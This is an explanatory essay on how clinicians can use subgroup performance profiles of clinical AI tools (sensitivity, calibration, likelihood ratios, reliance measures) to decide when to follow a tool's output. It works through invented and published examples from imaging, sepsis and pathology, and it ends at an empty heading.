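# How clinicians use detailed performance profiles of AI tools to judge when to rely on them

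## What a performance profile of a clinical AI tool contains

Clinical AI tools learn patterns from the records of past patients and apply them to new ones. Some read scans or biopsies, others estimate the risk of an illness such as sepsis, and clinicians remain responsible for how the output is used. A performance profile describes how well such a tool performs for particular patient groups and under particular conditions of use, and which types of error it makes. Aggregate accuracy, by contrast, is a single figure averaged over all the cases in a test. The hope is that clinicians who know where a tool is weak will rely on it appropriately, which means following it when that is the better choice and departing from it otherwise.

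An average can hide differences in how well a tool works for different groups of patients. Suppose a hospital tests a tool on 10,000 scans, one per patient. Most patients belong to group A. The rest, group B, might be people with a metal implant in the field of view.

| | Patients | With the disease | Found | Missed | False alarms | Correctly cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
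| Group A | 9,000 | 900 | 828 | 72 | 648 | 7,452 | 92% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 300 | 210 | 90 | 140 | 560 | 77% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,200 | 1,038 | 162 | 788 | 8,012 | 90.5% |

The tool is correct for 9,050 patients, so its aggregate accuracy is 90.5%. That figure is close to group A's 92% because nine in ten patients belong to group A. It is a poor guide to the tool's performance on group B, which accounts for a tenth of the scans but more than half of the missed patients.

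### The basic measures

Even within one group, accuracy can also make a useless program look good. Only 12% of these patients are ill, so a program that cleared everybody without looking at a scan would be 88% accurate. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, review 32 performance measures and point out that clearing everybody gives higher accuracy as the disease gets rarer. Other measures count missed illnesses and false alarms separately.

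Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom a tool flags. The invented tool flags 1,038 of 1,200, or 86.5%, with rates of 92% in group A and 70% in group B. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom a tool clears. The invented tool clears 8,012 of 8,800, or 91%, with rates of 92% in group A and 80% in group B.

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from patients' true condition, which the clinician does not yet know. Predictive values give the probability that the tool's output is correct. Of the 1,826 patients the tool flags, 1,038 are ill, so its positive predictive value is 57%. Of the 8,174 it clears, 8,012 are well, so its negative predictive value is 98%. These values depend on how common the disease is, so they change from group to group even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging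 ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* describes a stroke tool for MRI scans that wrongly marked a lesion in 175 of 363 patients who had only had a transient attack, for a specificity of 51.8%. Its positive predictive value was still 95.2%, because about nine in ten of the 3,986 patients had had a stroke.

Most tools produce a score or a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as positive. Lowering the threshold detects more disease but produces more false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this choice with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. In 894 women, that threshold flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 benign ones. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds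 from 5% to 40%, and each would have given the model a different sensitivity and specificity. A profile that leaves out the threshold is therefore hard to interpret.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking; ADNEX reached 0.91. Readers cannot calculate the invented tool's AUC from the table because the counts are for a single threshold. The AUC depends only on how patients are ranked, so dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change it, although even a woman at very high risk would then fall far below the threshold for surgery. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no AUC is high enough on its own to make a model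 useful.

That division would destroy calibration, the agreement between the probabilities a tool gives and how often the event occurs. Among patients given a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should have the disease. ADNEX ranked patients well, but the 894 women had 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. Like sensitivity, calibration can be good on average and poor in a subgroup.

### Breaking performance down

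*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb et al., 2026) gives clinicians seven questions to ask about any AI tool. One is whether the evidence covers patients like their own. Another is what happens when the tool is wrong, including which kinds of error it makes and which patients are harmed. To answer these questions, clinicians need performance results broken down by type of patient, conditions of use and type of error.

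Mammography offers an example of the breakdown by patient. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, studied 24,427 screening mammograms at Johns Hopkins, where a commercial tool called Transpara rates each examination as low, intermediate or elevated risk. They compared women with previous breast surgery, women with biopsy clips (small markers that stay in the breast after a biopsy) and women with neither. Counting intermediate and elevated scores together, the tool caught 92.1% of cancers in women with neither, 90.5% after surgery and 90.0% with clips, though the last two figures rest on only 21 and 20 cancers. A radiologist who knew only these sensitivities would not know that false alarms differed more between the groups. Among women without cancer, 2.7% of those with neither surgery nor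 clips got an elevated score, compared with 5.9% after surgery and 6.2% with clips.

The same study shows calibration failing in a subgroup. The manufacturer expects 167 cancers per 1,000 examinations with an elevated score. Ambinder and colleagues found 136 in the comparison group and about 49 in each of the other two. Cancer was about equally common in all three groups, at roughly 8 per 1,000 women, so differences in prevalence do not explain the gap.

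Conditions of use are the features of the setting that can change a tool's performance, such as the scanner, the ward, the image quality and the stage of the disease. The performance of the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a risk score every 15 minutes from the electronic record, depends heavily on the hospital. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version at four American health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own past patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 29, 35 and 37 at the other three, so a patient with a score of 20 would have been above that threshold only at Michigan.

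The developer also advises against using scores from the first hour when the patient has no blood count yet, and between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, met the criteria for sepsis in that window. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model does worse when sepsis begins in hospital than when patients arrive with it. They infer this from differences between the sites and did not measure it ward by ward, so it probably needs testing before it goes in a profile.

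An imaging tool's performance can depend on how the hospital acquires the scan. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* evaluates a tool that looks for lung clots on scans ordered for other reasons. The tool found 7 of 9 clots on scans taken in the late arterial phase, soon after the injection of contrast dye, and 9 of 16 on scans taken later, in the venous phase. These numbers are too small to show whether the difference is real. It may be more useful for a clinician to know that the tool never analysed 1,179 of the hospital's 5,523 scans, including those of three patients with clots. The hospital had not at first routed those patients' types of scan to the tool. A clinician who took the absence of a flag as a negative result would have been misled, and sensitivity calculated only on analysed scans does not account for these missed clots.

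Disease stage is harder for clinicians to use than other entries in a profile. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* breaks sensitivity down by scanner manufacturer, breast density, age, ethnicity, and tumour grade and size. A radiologist can look up the scanner and the patient's age before reading the mammogram, but a tumour's grade is known only after it has been found. The breakdown by grade therefore describes the tool well but doesn't help much with the next patient.

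The invented tool can make only two types of error, the missed case and the false alarm. Real tools that mark a location can also be right about the patient and wrong about the place. Ambinder and colleagues looked at 18 cancers that came to light in the year after a negative screen. The tool had given 10 of those examinations an intermediate or elevated score, but in 7 of the 10 it had marked a different part of the breast from the cancer. Scoring by examination, the usual method for these tools, counts all 10 as detections. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in British screening images with a different tool, whose maker, Lunit, funded the work. The tool's AUC fell slightly, from 0.942 to 0.929, when a detection required a mark in the right place. The AUC for human readers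 fell more, from 0.878 to 0.851.

A tool can also locate disease correctly but misjudge its severity. In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026) tested a program that reads prostate biopsies and suggests one of five grade groups, which largely determine treatment. It flagged all 109 slides with cancer, a sensitivity of 100%, but gave the exact grade for only 57 of them, and its errors were more often too high than too low. Several authors work for the company that makes the tool, which makes the unfavourable grading result rather more convincing. A pathologist who has this breakdown has reason to rely on the tool to pick out slides that need attention, but to grade those slides independently.

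Published studies should already contain much of the information for a profile. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah et al., 2025) sets out what researchers should report when they test a diagnostic AI tool. Under *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, they should name the devices that captured the data, justify the cut-offs, give the distribution of disease severity and cross-tabulate the tool's outputs against the true diagnoses. The checklist covers error analysis and fairness assessments only "if undertaken", so a study can comply with it without breaking down the tool's errors.

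### Explanations and confidence scores

A performance profile differs from two other kinds of information that clinicians may already see beside an AI output. The first is an explanation, which indicates what in the image or record produced a single output. In mammography, it is often a mark on the suspicious area. In one false alarm in the Johns Hopkins study, the tool circled a gel biopsy clip and gave a score of 70, and an ultrasound confirmed that only the clip was there. The circle showed the radiologist what the tool had reacted to, but only a profile can show how often the tool reacts to clips this way across thousands of other women.

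A confidence score is the tool's estimate, for the case at hand, of how likely its answer is to be correct or how likely the patient is to have the disease. The score is only as reliable as its calibration for similar patients. Transpara's elevated category looked the same on screen whether or not a woman had a clip, but the proportion of elevated cases that were cancer differed almost threefold between the two groups.

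A tool's confidence scores can carry some of the same information as a performance profile. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, the tool and the pathologist both got the diagnosis wrong in 19 of 920 assisted reviews. Those errors came from six cases, and the tool had given all six a low confidence score. Much of a profile would be redundant if a tool's probabilities were correct for every combination of patient characteristics, because clinicians could then use the score without considering subgroups. Van Calster and colleagues call this property strong calibration and consider it practically unachievable.

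### The argument for profiles

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, give the name behaviour description to a short statement, shown to a tool's user, of how it performs on one subgroup. They report that such statements helped people both to correct an AI's failures and to rely on it where it was more accurate. Carrying that result over to clinical work takes an argument with five premises:

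1. The tool's errors cluster in cases of a recognisable kind.
2. Researchers can measure those clusters, and the figures stay true where the tool is in use.
3. The facts reach clinicians in a form they understand.
4. Clinicians recognise such a case when it arises.
5. They then have something better to do than follow the tool.

Each premise can fail while the other four hold, and any one failure is enough to leave the patient no better off.

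The six pathology cases are good evidence that errors cluster, because all of them had artefacts, tangential cuts or an unusual presentation, such as an invasive cancer beneath a normal-looking surface. But breaking results down by subgroup doesn't always reveal a difference. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* found no difference in the sensitivity or specificity of a neck-fracture tool between age groups or scanner makers, although 155 fractures is a small number to split into subgroups. A large British breast-screening study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found no notable gap between the AI and the first human reader by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. Such results don't show whether the remaining errors are random or cluster around a feature that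 nobody tabulated.

Problems with measurement weaken the second premise. In the second-reader study of breast screening, 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers, too few for precise estimates of sensitivity. Figures from one setting can also be a poor guide to performance in another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first Epic Sepsis Model produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. Figures may also become outdated. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* warns that technological updates can change mammograms in ways that people may not notice but that alter an AI's output.

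Even if the figures are sound, the third premise cannot be taken for granted, because Abdelqader and colleagues think that few of the clinicians who act on these tools have seen the validation data. The fourth depends a good deal on the feature that defines the weak spot. Previous breast surgery is usually in the patient's record, and Ambinder and colleagues could identify it by searching reports for keywords. It would be much harder to tell when to doubt a tool that did badly on early sepsis, since a clinician who could already recognise early sepsis would hardly need the alert.

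The fifth premise is easy to overlook. In group B of the invented example, the tool clears 650 patients, of whom 90 are ill. A radiologist who knows this can reread all 650 scans, but this helps only if the second reading finds some of the 90 without adding too many false alarms. If the implant hides the disease from people as thoroughly as it does from the tool, the weakness shown in the profile is real, but the radiologist can do little about it except order a different test. The pathology study is more encouraging, because in four of its six cases pathologists had made the correct diagnosis when they read the slides without the AI.

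## What it means to rely on an AI tool appropriately

Clinicians rely on an AI tool when they let its output decide, wholly or partly, what happens to the patient. This behaviour is distinct from trust, which is an attitude towards the tool. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) follow research on automation in defining trust as the belief that a system will help someone reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and they could come to harm. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly separates the willingness to accept vulnerability from acting on advice. A doctor who doubts a sepsis alert may still order blood tests because hospital policy requires them, and a radiologist who thinks highly of a tool may overrule it on a particular scan.

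Questionnaires are weak evidence of how much people rely on an AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. In a study by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists' stated trust in an AI accounted for about 6% of the variation in how far they moved towards its advice.

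Agreement and acceptance also differ from reliance. A clinician agrees with a tool whenever its output matches their conclusion, even if they would have reached that conclusion without it. Acceptance is the willingness to use a tool at all, and a department can accept a tool even if its staff mostly ignore the outputs.

### Judging by outcome or by the information available

Suppose a radiologist thinks she sees a small fracture on a scan that the tool has cleared. Her department has kept records of such disagreements, and on scans of this kind the tool has been right 95 times in 100. She follows the tool, and the patient turns out to have a fracture.

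Many researchers call reliance appropriate when a person follows a correct output or rejects a wrong one. Following a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and object that nobody can apply it until the result is known. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment then went badly. They also imagine two identical loan applications on which an AI gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the advice counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other.

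Their alternative, strategy-graded reliance, means following the AI when it can be expected to do better than the person. By that standard, the radiologist relied on the tool appropriately, even though she over-relied on it in the usual sense. A colleague who overruled the tool on a hunch and happened to be right would have made a worse decision.

The better choice also depends on how much harm each error does. If a missed fracture does 30 times as much harm as an unnecessary second scan, a 5% chance of a fracture is enough to justify the scan. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this by scoring decisions on the value of their outcomes, so a mistake in a close call counts for less than a mistake where one option was clearly better.

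What a clinician can expect of a tool depends on what they know about it. Fok and Weld point out that someone who knows only an AI's past accuracy can do no better than always follow it or never follow it. Knowing more about the particular case lets them decide when to follow it. Experienced photographers, for example, override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it errs there. Knowing which type of output is less reliable also helps. If an AI rarely raises false alarms, a person can accept its positive outputs and examine the negative ones more closely. A performance profile could support this kind of selective reliance, which aggregate accuracy cannot.

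### How experiments measure reliance

In the usual experiment, each participant makes a decision alone, sees the AI's output and then decides again. The first decision gives researchers a baseline for judging whether the output changed anything. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found this sequence in 20 of them. It also found that 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, so the methods are better established than any findings about clinicians.

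When a question has two possible answers and a person and the AI disagree, one of them must be right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes the four possible results. In an invented example, a radiologist reads 100 scans and gets 70 right, while the tool gets 80 right. They disagree on 30 scans, and the tool is right on 20 of those and the radiologist on 10.

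| First decision | AI output | Final decision | Result | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 3 |

Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced two rates based on these counts in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their formulas. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of the participant's correctable mistakes that they correct by following the AI:

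$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{correct AI reliance}}{\text{correct AI reliance} + \text{incorrect self-reliance}} = \frac{6}{6 + 14} = 30\%$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of their correct first decisions that they keep when the AI contradicts them:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{correct self-reliance}}{\text{correct self-reliance} + \text{over-reliance}} = \frac{7}{7 + 3} = 70\%$$

Neither formula includes the 70 scans on which the radiologist and the tool agreed from the start, because if she keeps her answer, it is unclear whether she relied on the tool or ignored it. Simple agreement rates include these scans anyway. Assuming she kept all 70 answers, her final decision matches the tool's on 79 scans out of 100, but she changed her mind to follow it on only nine. Leaving out the agreements, however, misses some of the tool's influence, because an output can affect a clinician without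 changing her answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. If the tool confirms a radiologist's mistaken first impression, she may stop looking, and neither RAIR nor RSR would capture that effect.

Some researchers also count cases where the participant and the AI agree from the start. Raees and Papangelis describe what they call the traditional view, followed by ten of their 22 studies, in which a participant who starts wrong, sees a wrong output and stays wrong has over-relied on the AI. Another ten studies use RAIR and RSR. The remaining two use a scheme that labels a correct switch to the AI's answer "beneficial over-reliance". Readers therefore need to know how a study defines over-reliance to interpret the rate it reports.

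RAIR and RSR are also based on outcomes, and it may be impossible to reach 100% on both. Suppose the radiologist knows only that the tool is right in two out of three disagreements. If both types of error are equally harmful, her best policy is to follow it every time. She would then read 80 scans correctly instead of 73, but her RSR would be zero.

### Complementarity

Now suppose that 12 of the 30 disagreements concern patients with a metal implant. The tool is right on four of these and the radiologist on eight. Of the other 18, the tool is right on 16 and she is right on two. If she knows this pattern, she can trust her own reading when there is an implant and follow the tool when there is not. She would then be right on 84 scans, with an RAIR and an RSR of 80% each. Clinician and tool together would do better than either would alone, which is called complementarity.

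Many designers of such tools hope for complementarity, but it is uncommon. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A tool can still be useful when the pair does worse than the AI alone. The radiologist in the example improved from 70 correct scans to 73, although her department would have got more correct answers by using the tool's output without review.

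Guo and colleagues offer a way to find out where the missing performance went. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer, given that it differs from their own. The radiologist's is 9 in 30, or 30%. They then compare three scores:

- The benchmark is the best score possible with the information available. Here it is 84.
- The best score at the person's own reliance level comes from following the AI equally often but on the most promising cases. If the radiologist had followed the tool on nine of the 18 disagreements without an implant, she could have expected 77 correct scans.
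- Her actual score is 73.

The gap between 84 and 77 is the reliance loss, which in her case comes from following the tool too rarely. The gap between 77 and 73 is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong scans. Telling her that the tool is more accurate than she is might reduce the reliance loss. To reduce the discrimination loss, she needs information that distinguishes the tool's good outputs from its bad ones, and a profile is one possible source.

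Guo and colleagues argue that the outcome standard confuses following an AI too rarely with following it in the wrong cases. Researchers have found teams that did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people relied on it too little. They then traced most of the loss to wrong outputs that people had accepted, which suggests that people relied on it too much. Both findings can occur together when people follow the AI too rarely and also choose the wrong cases in which to follow it.

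A team's accuracy cannot separate the two problems either. As Mishra and colleagues point out, accuracy can rise because people follow more correct advice or because they get better at telling correct advice from incorrect. In their experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that assessed photographs and specifications separately. Showing participants that the two assessments agreed made them follow the AI more, although the AI was 75% accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. Reporting only one of the two rates could have made the examples look plainly good or bad.

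### An experiment with dermatologists

Küper and colleagues applied these measures to 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years' experience. In a 2023 web experiment, each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). They first gave a rating alone, then saw the AI's rating on the same scale and could change their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate. The AI was simulated, and it gave the right answer for 19 images and the wrong one for the other five, which were chosen at random. Ratings up to 40 counted as benign, ratings from 61 as malignant, and anything in between as wrong.

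The paper reports its main result inconsistently. The abstract gives an average improvement of 1%, while the results section says that accuracy rose from 63% to 65%. The published counts of individual decisions settle the matter:

| AI advice | Decisions | Right before advice | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4,237 | 67.3% | 70.5% |
| Incorrect | 1,115 | 51.0% | 43.9% |
| All | 5,352 | 63.9% | 64.9% |

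Correct advice helped a little and incorrect advice did more than twice as much harm per decision, but correct advice was almost four times as common, so the overall gain was one percentage point. The paper reports an effect size (Cohen's d) of 4.5, which would be enormous, but its test statistic implies about 0.2. The 4.5 appears to be the standard deviation of the change.

The dermatologists mostly kept to their first opinion, with a RAIR of 10.0% (139 of 1,384 decisions) and an RSR of 85.6% (487 of 569). In these 1,953 decisions, either the dermatologist or the AI was right at first but not both, and the AI was right in 71%. Someone who had copied the AI every time would have been right 79% of the time, so the experiment found nothing close to complementarity.

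It is harder to say whether the dermatologists relied on the AI inappropriately. They knew its accuracy, but they did not know that their own was about 64%, and they learned only at the end which advice had been wrong. A dermatologist who believed she was right nine times in ten had reason to keep her own answer when the AI disagreed. Her mistake would have been about her own ability, and a profile of the AI alone would not have corrected it. A profile also could not have helped her identify which advice to doubt, because the argument for profiles depends on errors being clustered, and the researchers had placed the AI's errors at random.

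It is also unclear how well the dermatologists told good advice from bad. Küper and colleagues conclude that the dermatologists relied more on correct advice, based on the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the AI's rating divided by the distance between that rating and the person's first one. The difference was statistically significant but so small that both averages round to 0.1. The counts of changed decisions seem to point the other way. Dermatologists corrected 10.0% of their wrong first decisions after correct advice, but abandoned 14.4% of their right ones after incorrect advice. However, the scoring makes that comparison uneven. A dermatologist who moved from a correct 35 to an undecided 45 counted as misled, while one who moved from a wrong 30 to an undecided 50 did not count as having taken the AI's advice.

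The definition of over-reliance matters even more. Under the definition RSR uses, the dermatologists over-relied in 82 of 569 decisions, or 14%. The traditional definition also counts the 543 decisions in which both the dermatologist and the AI were wrong and the dermatologist stayed wrong, which raises the rate for the same dermatologists and images to 625 of 1,115, or 56%.

Dermatologists who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, meaning they were more likely to follow its advice whether it was right or wrong. More experienced dermatologists showed the opposite pattern. Accuracy improved by 0.7 percentage points for those with up to five years in dermatology and 1.1 points for the rest, but this difference was not significant.

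### What reliance measures leave out

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that experiments of this kind miss much of what makes a tool useful to clinicians. They say that clinicians rarely just accept or reject an output, and may instead follow one part of a recommendation and leave the rest. They also think the AI's role in a study is often unrealistic. A tool that clinicians consult in an experiment may be unnecessary on a ward if its advice appears after they have entered the order.

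Their other two points are about what counts as success. The AI's task may be only a small part of what the clinician is trying to do, so a wrong diagnosis could still prompt a test or early follow-up that helps the patient. A tool may also prove valuable in ways its designers didn't intend, such as helping a doctor explain a decision to a patient or colleague.

Researchers can meet some of these objections with better measurement. The weight of advice captures partial reliance when the decision is a number, though it would not work for a treatment plan with several components. Experimenters can also show the AI's output where it would appear in practice. Sivaraman and colleagues would keep measures of trust and reliance, but they ask for experiments that fit the clinician's wider work. They accept that calibrating reliance is essential when opaque or error-prone systems perform tasks on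 which lives depend.

Their criticism is strong for systems that suggest treatments or retrieve information, where there may be no single right answer to follow, but weaker for tools that flag or clear scans. The radiologist reading a scan is answering the same question as the tool, and a missed cancer is itself a harm. Reliance measures are also well suited to testing whether a profile changes which outputs people follow.

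The point about the clinician's wider goal is the hardest to answer. Guo and colleagues' framework can weigh errors by their consequences, but the person still chooses between their own answer and the AI's. The dermatologists in the web experiment had only an image and a rating scale, with no patient history and no way to order a biopsy. A rating of 50 counted as a wrong answer, although in a clinic that much doubt might have led to a biopsy that settled the diagnosis.

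## Using a profile to weigh one output for one patient

A clinician looking at one output wants to know how likely it is to be right. For the invented tool, she can work this out by regrouping its counts by output. In group A, the tool flags 1,476 patients, of whom 828 are ill, so a positive output is right 56% of the time. In group B, the patients with an implant, it flags 350, of whom 210 are ill, so a positive output is right 60% of the time. The difference between the groups is much larger for negative outputs. The tool clears 7,524 patients in group A, of whom 72 (about 1%) have the disease, and 650 in group B, of whom 90 (14%) have it.

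The tool is 92% accurate in group A and 77% accurate in group B, but its positive outputs are slightly more credible in group B. For a patient with an implant, a radiologist therefore has more reason to doubt a negative output, but not a positive one. If she knew only the two accuracy figures, she might doubt both.

### Prevalence and error rates

The groups differ in two ways. The disease is three times as common in group B, and the tool makes more errors of both types there. Changing one of these at a time shows what each contributes:

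| Tool's error rates | Share of patients who are ill | Positive outputs that are right | Negative outputs that miss disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in group A | 10% (as in A) | 56% | 1.0% |
| As in group A | 30% (as in B) | 83% | 3.6% |
| As in group B | 10% (as in A) | 28% | 4.0% |
| As in group B | 30% (as in B) | 60% | 13.8% |

For positive outputs, the two differences almost cancel. Higher prevalence alone would raise the share that are right from 56% to 83%, but the tool's poorer performance in group B brings it back down to 60%. For negative outputs, both differences increase the share that miss disease. Either one alone would raise it to about 4%, and together they raise it to 14%.

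A predictive value therefore applies only where the disease is about as common as it was among the patients in the profile. If another hospital scanned implant patients routinely and only 10% of them were ill, the 60% in the profile would fall to 28% there, even if the tool's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. A profile that gives sensitivity, specificity and prevalence for each group lets the hospital recalculate the predictive value for its own patients. Von Felten and colleagues give a well-known example from mammography. When 1% of the women tested have cancer, only about 7% of the positive results from a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity are right. Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common a disease is.

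### Starting from the clinician's own suspicion

Predictive values treat the patient as an average member of the group, but the clinician usually knows more than that. She may have examined the patient or read the notes. A likelihood ratio lets her start from her own estimate. It compares how often an output occurs in patients with the disease and in patients without it:

$$\text{LR}_{+} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{specificity}} \qquad \text{LR}_{-} = \frac{1 - \text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}}$$

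For a negative output, the ratio is 0.08/0.92, or 0.087, in group A and 0.30/0.80, or 0.375, in group B. A ratio of 1 would mean the output carried no information, and a negative output is more reassuring the closer its ratio is to 0.

The clinician multiplies the patient's odds of disease by the likelihood ratio for the tool's output. The odds are the probability that the patient is ill divided by the probability that the patient is well. Suppose she puts the risk at 20% before seeing the output, so the odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. After a negative output, the odds in group A become 0.25 × 0.087 = 0.022, a probability of about 2%. In group B they become 0.25 × 0.375 = 0.094, a probability of about 9%, which is about four times the risk in group A.

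The clinician has put both patients at 20%. A positive output has a likelihood ratio of 11.5 in group A and 3.5 in group B, so it raises that estimate to 74% in group A and 47% in group B. Positives had the higher predictive value in group B because the predictive values used each group's own prevalence, which is higher in group B. Her 20% estimate must already account for the implant, including the higher rate of illness among patients with implants, so adjusting again for group B's prevalence would count the implant twice.

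### When to act, check or ignore

A probability doesn't settle what to do. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, give a simple rule for a choice between two options. The clinician should act when the odds of disease exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{c_{\text{false alarm}}}{c_{\text{miss}}}$$

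The researchers used the cases in which radiologists recommended treatment or follow-up to work out how bad they seemed to consider a false alarm compared with a miss. The median radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad, so under the rule that radiologist would act once the probability passed one in three.

Besides treating a patient or sending them home, clinicians can often test further. Suppose a further test settles the diagnosis and does one unit of harm through expense, delay and discomfort, while needless treatment does three units and a missed case does 30. If the patient's probability of disease is *p*, sending them home does 30*p* units of harm on average, and treating them does 3(1 − *p*). Testing therefore does the least harm when *p* is between 1/30 (3.3%) and 2/3 (67%). Below that range it is better to send the patient home, and above it to treat.

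Here is what the rule recommends for patients whom the clinician first put at 20%:

| | Using the tool's aggregate figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a negative output | 3.6%: test | 2.1%: clear | 8.6%: test |
| After a positive output | 71%: treat | 74%: treat | 47%: test |

A clinician who knew only the aggregate figures would test both patients after a negative output and treat both after a positive one. The profile changes two of these four decisions. After a negative output, she would no longer test the patient in group A, and after a positive one, she would test the patient in group B before treating. If she had put each patient's risk at 5% before seeing the output, a negative output would lower it to 0.5% in group A and 1.9% in group B, and she would clear both. So a large difference between groups may not change the decision for a particular patient, while a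 small one can if the estimate is close to a threshold.

The thresholds also depend on how good the check is. If the only available check is to reread the scan, and rereading finds just a third of the cases the tool missed, then rereading prevents 10*p* units of harm and is worth doing only when *p* is above 10%. It would no longer be worth doing for the patient in group B, whose *p* is 8.6%.

### When clinician and tool miss the same cases

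A clinician can validly multiply her own odds of disease by the tool's likelihood ratio only if the tool's error rates do not depend on what she already thinks. Among patients who are ill, for example, the tool must be no more likely to miss those who look well to her. This assumption, called conditional independence, is doubtful when her judgment and the tool's output are based on the same scan.

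Suppose a radiologist working alone does as well as the tool in group B. She clears 650 patients, of whom 90 are ill, so a patient she has cleared has a 14% chance of disease. The tool then clears the same patient. Applying the ratio of 0.375 lowers the estimate to 5.7%, which is correct if the tool's errors are unrelated to hers. In that case, the tool would clear 27 of the 90 ill patients she missed and 448 of the 560 well patients she cleared, and 27 out of 475 is 5.7%.

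Suppose the implant hides the disease from both her and the tool, so the tool misses the same 90 patients she missed. Its false alarms are still unrelated to hers. Among the patients she cleared, the tool also clears all 90 who are ill and 448 who are well, so 90 of those 538, or 16.7%, are ill. A negative output should make her slightly more worried, because the tool flags some of the well patients she cleared but none of the ill ones.

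The radiologist needs the likelihood ratio among patients she would assess the same way as this one. In the example it is 1.25, which can't be calculated from the tool's sensitivity and specificity alone. A department could estimate it by recording each radiologist's first opinion alongside the tool's output and the eventual diagnosis.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) separates the value of an AI's information on its own from the value it adds to what the human already knows. The added value can be close to zero if the AI mostly repeats the clinician's evidence. It can also exceed the value of the AI's information alone. With a rare disease, for example, a doctor's bedside observations and an AI's reading of the laboratory results may each provide too little confidence to justify treatment, but provide enough together.

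Someone who combined the two sources perfectly could never do worse by seeing the AI's output. Amin and colleagues ask what happens to a person who treats overlapping evidence as if it were new, such as a physician who doesn't realise that a recommendation already takes account of the key test results and adds them in again. When the overlap is small, this person still benefits from the AI. At intermediate levels of overlap, the AI makes their decisions worse unless it is accurate enough to outweigh the double counting. When the overlap is large, the best arrangement is always for either the human or the AI to decide alone. These results come from a mathematical model and don't measure how much overlap there is in any real clinic. They do suggest that a profile should list the tool's inputs, since a clinician can't estimate the overlap without knowing them.

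### An experiment with radiologists

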